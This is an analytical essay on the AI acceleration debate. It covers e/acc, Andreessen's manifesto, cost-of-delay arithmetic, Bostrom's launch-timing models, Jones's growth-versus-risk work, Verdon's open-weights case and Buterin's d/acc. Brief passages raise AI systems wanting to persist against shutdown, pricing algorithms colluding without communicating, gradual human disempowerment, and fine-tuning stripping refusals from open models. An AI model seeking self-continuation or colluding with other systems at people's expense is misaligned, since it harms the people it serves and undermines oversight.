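Early in 2023, bayeslord and Beff Jezos held a live audio discussion on Twitter with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and of Andreessen Horowitz, one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. In the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Andreessen calls himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said most accelerationists wanted to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he just wanted more technology and economic growth. He thought slow progress made people forgo enormous benefits. He also thought it had soured politics, because people fight over who gets what when the economy isn't growing. He concluded that "we need to slam the throttle forward as hard as possible" and asked whether that was e/acc. Jezos replied, "Nailed it," although Andreessen's summary didn't mention thermodynamics.

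Other well-known technologists adopted the label, including Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Some put "e/acc" in their display names. The founders also tried to sound less alarming. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord insisting that they valued work on making AI reliable and only wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October, argued that economies can grow in only three ways: with more people, more natural resources or better technology. Andreessen reasoned that only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations are levelling off and resources have limits. He borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who thought people were the machine's temporary host, but Andreessen wrote that it "works for us".

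In his most quoted lines, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths "that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder". His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who was due at Schumer's AI forum the following week. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* called the position Andreessen was attacking a strawman, since most people who want rules for AI like technology.

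On 1 December, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White that identified Verdon as Beff Jezos. By then he had left Google and founded Extropic, a startup designing computer chips for AI. The next day, Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023) attacked Forbes for revealing his legal name against his wishes. Baker-White's editors had judged that revealing it was in the public interest. Verdon responded by posting a photograph of himself under his real name. The exposure probably helped the movement, because he could now speak for it in public. By the end of the month, Mollman's *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (2023) had reported Verdon's opinion that the two billionaires had earned the right to shape that future.

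### Stagnation since the 1970s

Andreessen was repeating an idea that had circulated among technologists for a decade. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the American economy had reached a plateau. In 2019, he and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new academic field to study what causes progress.

The claim is roughly right for the United States. Between 1947 and 1973, American businesses raised their output per hour of work by about 2.8% a year. Since then the average has been a little under 2%, despite a better decade around 2000. Over 50 years, growth of 2.8% a year makes output per hour four times as large, while growth of 1.8% makes it only 2.4 times as large. But much of the world did well in the same half-century. China and India grew faster than they ever had, and global life expectancy rose from under 60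 to 73.

The cause of the slowdown in growth is less clear. In the Twitter discussion, Andreessen blamed a change in culture, and above all the precautionary principle, which he thought gives moral credit to people who stop things. Cowen put more weight on easy gains running out. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as they had in the early 1970s. Few regulations limit how small a transistor can be, so at least in that industry, new ideas seem to have become harder to find. Deregulation wouldn't fix that, but AI might if it could do the work of many more researchers. Cowen's explanation may therefore be a better argument for AI than Andreessen's.

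Technology has done a great deal to reduce misery. For most of history about half of all children died before adulthood, and now fewer than one in twenty die before the age of five. But governments built many of the sewers and ran the vaccination campaigns that helped reduce these deaths. Charitable foundations and governments also paid for the research that began the Green Revolution, which Andreessen credits with solving starvation. So the record supports technology more clearly than it supports leaving technology to the market.

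### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen didn't estimate how many deaths a delay would cause. We can get an upper limit by assuming that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived.

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so a one-year delay would lose 62 million lives. Each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected 82 million deaths, or 1% of everyone alive. The delay therefore saves more present lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 62/82, or about 0.75, of a percentage point. The exact threshold is slightly lower because some people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk starts at 20%, for example, the threshold is about 0.6 of a percentage point.

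No AI will end all death at once, and most people who die this year are old, so curing what kills them might give them only another ten years or so. Extinction would cost the average person about 40. If AI prevents a share *s* of deaths and gives each person it saves *y* more years, the break-even reduction in risk is roughly

0.76 × *s* × *y*/40 percentage points.

| What AI would do | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
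|---|---|
| End all death | 0.76 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths, giving 40 more years each | 0.38 points |
| Prevent all deaths for a time, giving 10 more years each | 0.19 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths, giving 10 more years each | 0.09 points |
| Prevent all 1.2 million annual road deaths, giving 40 more years each | 0.015 points |

On the last line, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 7,000. New treatments take years to test, but this makes little difference, because starting a year later still delays the cures by a year.

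The break-even point remains 0.76 even if AI would greatly extend lives. If AI gave everyone another 1,400 years, each person who died during the delay would lose those years, but so would everyone in an extinction. The two effects cancel, so much longer lives do not strengthen the case for hurrying.

Whether a year could reduce the risk by that much depends on how large the risk is. At 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about a fourteenth of it in the year, which seems achievable. At 1% they would have to remove three-quarters of it, and at 0.5% even eliminating the risk would not justify a year's delay in this way. Accelerationists who put the risk near zero are therefore right to oppose delay if their estimate is correct, but the number of preventable deaths is not evidence for that estimate.

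Calling delay "murder" would also make murderers of drug regulators, who let some patients die while waiting for trial results because untested drugs kill people too. The same standard would hold developers responsible for deaths caused by moving too fast.

### Counting future generations

All of these calculations leave out people who don't exist yet. Bostrom counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He imagined our descendants using the energy of all the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies to run simulated human minds, and estimated that each second of delay in reaching that stage loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives. That seems to be an overwhelming reason to hurry.

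Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because extinction would lose all of those lives permanently. If the future will last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total value. One percentage point of extinction risk reduces the expected total by a hundredth, which is ten million times as much. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

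This argument assumes that creating a happy person is just as good as saving one. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the 10<sup>29</sup> lives do not count. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that people who hold the person-affecting view have more reason to care about speed, and more than twenty years later he worked out how much more.

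### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Bostrom was an unlikely ally for accelerationists, since Bayeslord had told Andreessen that he started e/acc partly because of a 2019 paper by Bostrom, which Bayeslord took to recommend worldwide surveillance and a world government. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argued that people alive today should accept a surprisingly high risk from AI. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he thought it was more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he wrote that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," reversing the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

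His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposed, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

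(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Before launch, people die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub>, and after a successful launch at a much lower rate *m*<sub>1</sub>. Meanwhile safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom calculated the wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life:

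| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The top row looks reckless, but it follows from the first model. If waiting doesn't make AI any safer, the only alternative to gambling now is to gamble later, after more people have died, and a 95% risk is still below the 97% limit. In the other rows, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

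(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*),

where *λ* is the speed of safety progress as a continuous rate. When the risk halves every year, *λ* is 0.69 and the launch should come at a risk of about 3.4%. Starting from 20%, that takes 2.6 years.

These numbers make short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom assumed a constant death rate and an average of 40 years left to live, which means one in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year. The real rate is 0.76%, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. His model therefore overestimates deaths in the first year of waiting by more than a factor of three. With the real rate, the 2.6 years becomes a little over four, and the launch should wait until the risk is about 1%.

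The answers also depend on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom tried discounting future years at 3% annually, a common rate in economics. The promised 1,400 years are then worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the life people would have anyway is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%, and if the risk is 50% and safety does not improve, never launching is the best choice in the model. Assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now raises the limit to about 72%.

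A more detailed version separates building AGI from deploying it. Bostrom expected safety research to speed up once researchers had the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and researchers reduce it by 5% a year until AGI exists. They then reduce it at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, before progress slows again. The best policy is to pause for about nine months between building AGI and deploying it. If AGI could be built immediately, the best policy would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom used the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to describe building AGI quickly and pausing before deployment.

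So the case for speed depends on that burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed, and on developers being able to stop once they have AGI. Bostrom wrote that whoever is ahead leads by only "a small number of months", which is shorter than the pause he recommends. A company that hurried to build AGI in order to pause afterwards might be unable to do so without losing its lead. He also warned that badly designed pauses could drive the work into secret or military projects, and said that his models don't support any particular policy.

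### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, was appalled by Bostrom's argument. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objected that Bostrom never mentioned consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a few developers could impose the risks of AI on everyone on Earth. Häggström thought requiring every person's agreement would be too much, but asked for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubted that people want what the model assumes they want. He expected that the average person would accept less than even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

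The surgery analogy is also weak because a patient's children go on living if the patient dies. Bostrom considered family attachments and argued that they roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and the young would hurry for the sake of their parents. But his argument covers only attachments between people alive now, and many people also want humanity to continue after they die.

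Readers debated this in the comments on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One imagined asking a politician about a world in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until death. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, though on a strictly person-affecting view little has gone wrong. The same reader pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a small chance of immortality. By Bostrom's figures, they should have done so for any chance above 3%, so we may exist only because they never had the option.

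Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, and that it could be one of several considerations in a reasonable person's ethics. He added that governments behave more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

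Another commenter defended him by citing a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people, when asked directly, don't regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But they also found that this was partly because people were thinking of the immediate victims, and that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when told that the future would otherwise be very good. Ordinary opinion therefore doesn't clearly support either *Astronomical Waste* or the 2026 paper. But even a modest concern for future generations would greatly lower the acceptable risk, because extinction would affect so many of them.

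### Growth against existential risk

Andreessen cared about prosperity as well as death, and Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, had already compared the two in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones imagined an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then switch it off, which ends both the growth and the danger.

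Another year of AI is worth having as long as the extra income outweighs the extra risk. Suppose people value a year of life at *v* times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for one more year raises their consumption by 10%, but its risk is equivalent to losing 1% of *v*. They should therefore continue until *v* reaches 10. Jones estimated that *v* is now about 6 in the United States. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while they still have only one life.

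How fast *v* rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. In Jones's first case, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they start rich or poor. It then takes 40 years for *v* to reach 10, by which time incomes are 55 times higher and the chance that AI has killed everyone is one in three. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cut-off would be 5 instead of 10, and since *v* is already above 5, people should never switch the AI on.

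In the second case the value of extra income falls faster, so an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much when income doubles. The AI should then run for only about four and a half years, for a total risk of about 4%. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so no amount of wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven. Most economists think the second case is closer to how people behave. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that, with realistic aversion to risk, a benevolent planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe.

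Jones found that if AI also lowers mortality by curing diseases, the acceptable risk rises steeply even in the second case. Extra income matters less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life is still valuable to them. Bostrom assumed that extra years also lose some value as they add up, though much less than extra income does in Jones's model. Under his assumption, doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, so they would risk death to double it only if their chance of surviving was better than 60%. The accelerationist case is therefore much stronger when it rests on longer lives than when it rests on abundance, the manifesto's main subject.

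Growth might also make people safer. Bostrom describes a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity is in a dangerous period, because it can already build technologies that might destroy it but is still too poor to put much money into safety. Since richer societies value safety more, faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the danger for a while. The argument works if the danger builds up with time, as it does with nuclear weapons, which could go off in any year that countries have them. It is weaker if most of the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, because reaching that step sooner leaves less time to prepare.

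The person deciding may also accept more risk than everyone else would. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who want to live longer should gamble even more. He concluded that better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

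Models this simple are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's work to ask when society should pause AI. Houlden added a correction in 2025 because an error in the code had stopped the program from finding the best answer. With the error fixed, pausing came out as the best choice in cases where it had not before.

In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones found that even people who care only about themselves should want to spend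 far more on AI safety than anyone does now. Unlike a delay, this spending doesn't require patients to wait for cures, so someone who accepts Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths could still support it.

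## Many competing AIs, or defensive technology first (2023 to 2026)

Accelerationists also have a political objection to AI safety that doesn't depend on their arguments about thermodynamics or growth rates. They expect safety rules to leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, which they fear more than AI itself. They would rather spread AI as widely as possible, so that many systems check one another.

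Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of this fear. But he thinks a world full of powerful AI will be safe only if people build defences against it. In November 2023 he proposed d/acc, which would accelerate defensive and decentralising technologies in preference to others.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the paper that had alarmed bayeslord, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons do not quite qualify, because they need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. No government could have guarded those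 ingredients, and among billions of people a few would have used them.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, nobody can make states cooperate, and people have many different motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

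He then finds only two remedies that could deal with black balls in general: far stronger preventive policing and effective global governance. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that streams video and sound to computers, which look for signs that someone is building a weapon. He doesn't recommend this system and warns that it could serve a tyranny. He argues only that anyone judging surveillance or world government should count protection from black balls among the benefits.

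In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, bayeslord said he was "super paraphrasing" when he described Bostrom's paper as recommending a global panopticon. He had taken the paper more seriously after Covid, and as Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, gained political influence. His paraphrase is unfair to Bostrom, but his alarm had some basis, because someone convinced that the paper's hypothesis was true would have a strong reason to want the panopticon.

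### Verdon's case for spreading AI

Bayeslord argued that locking the best models away is itself dangerous. If a few systems are far more capable than the rest, anyone who steals or copies one gains a huge advantage over a society that has never had to cope with it. Releasing models as companies build them lets banks, hospitals and software makers adapt gradually. He called this "alpha dissipation", after "alpha", the traders' word for an edge over the market.

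Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for more than two and a half hours in early 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. They started with whether governments should ban any technology at all. Verdon stressed adaptability and the danger of too much law. They discussed leaded petrol, which refiners sold for decades after doctors had warned about the lead, and which disappeared because governments banned it. They also discussed a hypothetical method of collapsing the vacuum, which would give nobody a defence even if it were widely shared. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, in which case a violent enough event could start a bubble that expands at close to the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

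They also discussed publishing the designs of the F-16 fighter jet. The comparison makes open-source AI look safer than it is, because F-16 plans are useless without an aircraft industry. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are the finished product, and anyone with enough chips can run them.

Chips therefore matter as much as weights, and Verdon's next proposal covered them. *Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2024 interview in *Reason*, raised the question of a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the US constitutional right to bear arms. Verdon expanded on the idea in the summer of 2026 in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a conversation with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. He wants the First Amendment to protect what machines write, and he wants a right to own computing power so that no government can ban private AI.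 He said that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap in computing power should be smaller. Eventually, everyone would own a personal AI that learns from its owner and works as an extension of them.

Hsu argued against controlling AI from the centre. He said a slowdown would fail if even one country kept building, so someone would need authority over every AI laboratory on Earth and could use it to rule everyone else. Verdon added that such positions attract people who want power. He thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a good person, but that someone worse could take over the company and whatever it has built. He also thinks that if each great power ends up with one dominant AI, they may fight very large wars.

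Much of this is plausible. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over far more customers than a small one, so heavy rules do favour incumbents. But AI development also concentrates without rules, because few can afford to train the best models. And limiting the largest training runs doesn't require monitoring everyone's computers, at least at first, since those runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Verdon's argument is stronger if training becomes cheap, because a limit would then have to cover ever smaller computers, and enforcing it would increasingly resemble the surveillance he fears.

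His position has softened since 2022. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is needed. He could accept a simple, high-level rule for AI, like the interest rate a central bank sets for a whole economy, but he thinks every current proposal is wrong and prefers no regulation for now. He talks about symbiosis between people and machines and about aligning each with the other. He says the "greatest danger" is a large gap in AI power between one group and the rest. He still argues from physics, treating energy use as the measure of progress and pleasure and pain as poor substitutes for it.

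### Whom a balance of power protects

In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria would not let one another grow too strong, and they kept the balance by dividing up Poland. After the third partition, in 1795, Poland was gone and the three powers were still roughly equal. A balance of power protects those who have power, but people without it are safe only if one of the powers needs them or cares about them, or if attacking them is not worth it.

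Under Verdon's plan, a personal AI would give each person some power. The plan depends on somebody having solved alignment, because the AI must be faithful to its owner. If nobody has, everyone gets an AI they can't rely on to protect them. Verdon answers that present systems have little interest in their own survival, since they start up, do a bit of work from their notes and shut down. He conceded to Hsu that this could change, and that the machines might then want to persist. In that case, he said, people who threaten to bomb data centres would be provoking the war they fear. He may be right, but the machines' goals would then matter a great deal, and having more machines wouldn't ensure that those goals were good.

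Even faithful AIs may not protect their owners where attack is easier than defence. To take invented numbers, suppose AI enables a million people to create a pandemic, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing it in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then almost 10% a year, and 86% over 20 years. The threat of retaliation would hardly lower the risk. Buterin points out that nobody may be able to tell who released a virus, and some attackers don't care whether they survive. Verdon told the documentary makers that the antidote to misuse is a better AI that strengthens every system people rely on. That could well work for software, since a program that finds a flaw can often write the repair, and the repair can reach millions of machines overnight, but human bodies can't be updated that way.

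The systems might also cooperate with one another at people's expense. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues put simple pricing programs into a simulated market and let them learn by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a while, then returned to the higher price. The effect weakened as the number of sellers grew from two to four, which supports the accelerationists' preference for many players, but it didn't disappear. Advanced AIs could also negotiate openly, and many may be copies of the same few models. If ten thousand companies run the same downloaded weights, their systems share the same faults and have little of the variety that Verdon values.

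The hardest case for e/acc is one in which people lose influence gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, generates most of the tax revenue and fights the wars, that need goes away. Each company or government hands decisions to AI because its rivals have done so. This requires no attack, conspiracy or disobedient AI. As people lost income, they would also lose political influence, which would make their income harder to protect.

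Horses went through something like this. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. No farmer or tractor company set out to harm them, and more competition between farmers would only have sped up the decline. People are better placed, because they can vote and own property. The best reply Verdon's programme offers is that most people might do very well if everyone owned some of the AIs and chips and lived on the income from them. That arrangement relies on governments continuing to respect the property of people they no longer need.

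Verdon doesn't really dispute the forecast. He told Hsu that people who stay biological and unchanged will "progressively become low fitness and die out", and described the choice as "accelerate or die". He expects some people to alter their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to develop independently, and says he is at peace with all of these outcomes. For someone who wants ordinary people to keep a say in their future, this is an argument against leaving the outcome to competition.

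### How far open-weight models have spread AI

Accelerationists who argue for diffusion can point to companies that already publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. Participants in the 2023 discussion celebrated the leak of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta. Verdon predicted that the big laboratories would run out of data and that many smaller, specialised models would overtake theirs. Bayeslord was more cautious, saying that AI would become more centralised over the next couple of years if making models bigger kept improving them.

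By late 2026 the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. Accelerationists have largely got the open weights they wanted. But large companies, not volunteers, made these models and could stop publishing them at any time. Having a downloaded model also doesn't make someone the equal of a company that runs millions of copies, and the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released.

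A lag of a given number of months also means a larger gap in capability when AI progress is faster. If AI began to speed up its own development tenfold, a leader three months ahead would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A balance that looks stable at today's pace might not last through such a speedup.

The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, because while a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, the developer can refuse harmful requests and cut off accounts. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and a modest amount of further training removes the refusals. So diffusion is fairly safe where defenders can prepare faster than the ability spreads. Six months is a long time for repairing software, though many organisations still won't install the repairs, but it is a short time for medicine. The first fully tested Covid vaccine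 was approved in 2020, nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and that was a record. Verdon wants to shorten the delay for the sake of equality, but that would also give defenders less time to prepare.

### Buterin's four kinds of defence

Buterin took the title of his November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", from the argument Andreessen had started a month earlier. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, remarked that the essay may be the only thing that Andreessen and a popular account warning of extinction by AI have both shared approvingly.

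Buterin agreed with e/acc that technology has improved life enormously and that even ten years' delay would do great harm. He thought American drug regulators were much too slow. But he didn't believe in a techno-capital machine that fixes its own problems. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after governments and engineers worked on them for decades because of climate change. In his view, people had to choose those directions deliberately, because the pursuit of profit alone wouldn't have led there. He also asked whether e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons amounted to betting that America will always be both the strongest country and a good one.

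Buterin also disagreed with much of the safety movement, because so many of its plans involve giving a small group great power and hoping it turns out well. Dictators have always depended on officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. If AI did the surveillance and robots did the fighting, five people might control a country indefinitely. Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. They overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he named.

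His alternative starts from the balance between attack and defence. Where defence is easy, he argued, small and free communities can survive without a strong protector, as the Swiss did in their mountains. So people should develop technologies that make defence easier, and he sorted them into four groups:

- **Large-scale physical defence** includes local supplies of food and power, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, and satellite internet like the service that kept Ukraine connected.
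- **Biological defence** includes cleaner indoor air, cheap tests, early detection and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Buterin has funded such work through Balvi, which he set up after an unexpected windfall of cryptocurrency in 2021.
- **Cyber defence** includes safer operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography with which someone can prove, for example, that they are a citizen without revealing which one.
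- **Information defence** covers disputes over who the attacker is. His main example is Community Notes on Twitter, which favours corrections that people from opposing political camps both rate as helpful.

Bostrom had recommended something similar in 2002 under the name differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. E/acc's political alarm and the main idea of its moderate rival both go back to Bostrom. Buterin added the condition that a defence shouldn't require people to trust a central authority.

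In *Vitalik's new article*, a translation of his follow-up essay "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. The virus could be five times as bad as Covid. Pocket devices detect it in the air, laboratories prepare to make a vaccine from public instructions, and filters are already running in most buildings. About 60% of people follow their devices' advice to wear masks or stay at home. Nobody forces the rest to comply, and the epidemic fades within two months.

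As a rough example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve this to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut what they pass on by two-thirds, the average falls to 0.9. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out even though 40% of people ignored the advice.

Defensive technology deals with the cheap attacks that a balance of power can't deter, and it is useful even if fears about AI prove exaggerated. Whether it would stop a superintelligence is much less clear. Filters and secure phones close some of the routes such a system might take, but it would look for others. People also had decades to respond to the smog and the ozone hole, whereas if one failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to build the next version.

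### Liability and a pause button

AI safety researchers made the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. They told him that his programme would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In that case, they said, air filters wouldn't be enough, and governments would have to slow the dangerous work down. In 2025 he considered what he would support if they were right.

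He was wary of detailed rules. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He didn't think it threatened open-source developers, few of whom spend close to that much. But the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model for about $6 million, so the threshold was out of date within months. He also thought armed forces were the most likely to cause a disaster, and governments usually exempt them from their own rules.

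Buterin put liability first on his list, since it can make people pay for harm without anyone having to predict which technology will cause it. He thought making users liable gives the best incentives, because users who have to answer for the results will prefer AI that amplifies their own thinking over AI that acts by itself. He also considered making developers, deployers and the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give them all a reason to improve their security. But companies can't pay damages beyond their assets, and no one can sue after a disaster that kills everyone. So liability helps most with accidents that society survives, though it could also help prevent a fatal one if companies learn enough from smaller accidents.

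If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. A 90% cut lasting two years would leave only as much computing as 2.4 months at full power, and a 99% cut would leave about a week's worth. Windows Central quotes him as saying that a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency, though that figure is rhetorical.

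In the most elaborate version, every industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives new signatures each week from three international bodies. Home computers would be exempt. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could switch off rivals while exempting friends. This cleverly answers e/acc's fear of favouritism, but some central power would remain, because any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. The scheme would also need a way to handle the millions of chips already in use without the lock, and countries that make their own chips.

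### Inventions that nothing can defend against

The physicist Michael Nielsen liked Buterin's essay because it didn't force everything into one grand vision, but he noticed that it left open how markets would come to pay for defence. Buterin's own biological projects show the problem, since much of their money came from a lucky gift.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group cheaply do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks it probably will under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He argues that science has uncovered unexpected dangers before. Someone who had never heard of nuclear physics would find it absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought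 together in the right way. More recently, researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. These examples don't prove that a recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen says his belief rests partly on intuitions that physicists tend to have and economists don't.

Nielsen's analysis partly supports d/acc. Whether a discovery is ruinous can depend on what people invented before it. For example, the world would have been different if a missile shield had come before long-range missiles. But some recipes might be "dominant", meaning that no defence works against them, whatever the order of invention. Nielsen thinks easily made self-replicating machines could be one. People could protect themselves from a dominant recipe only by avoiding the research that leads to it, which raises Bostrom's questions about policing again.

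Sorting defensive technologies from offensive ones is also difficult. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". For example, an AI that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. Buterin accepts that the categories blur, but compares defence to freedom, a concept people find useful even though they disagree about its boundaries. His comparison seems right for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons, but it helps much less with general-purpose AI, the technology that most needs sorting.

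Nielsen also thinks the usual question about AI, whether it will turn on people, is too narrow. An obedient superintelligence could do as much harm in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult as a rebellious one acting alone. He thinks the danger is the amount of power it confers. Verdon starts from a similar thought and concludes that everyone should have that power. His conclusion is reasonable for powers that people can defend against, but disastrous for a recipe for ruin.

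### Where e/acc and d/acc agree

Verdon and Buterin debated in 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z, which reposted the debate in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both distrust any plan to put one company or government in charge of AI, and both support open-source software and AI that people run on their own machines. Both also think regulators undercount the deaths that delay causes.

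a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes the dispute as one over whether to go as fast as possible or more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. But they also disagree about whether anyone can choose the direction. Verdon told Hsu that "anything that can happen will happen" and that nobody has the power to stop it. Buterin thinks purely decentralised acceleration may prevent a dictatorship and still leave humanity as a whole weak beside its machines. Nuclear non-proliferation has held back a technology for decades, he notes, though he doubts that such restraint can last forever. He expects people to keep their influence in the long run only by joining closely with AI, and merging with machines is on Verdon's list of possible futures too.

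## The argument for accelerating brain-computer interfaces (2024)

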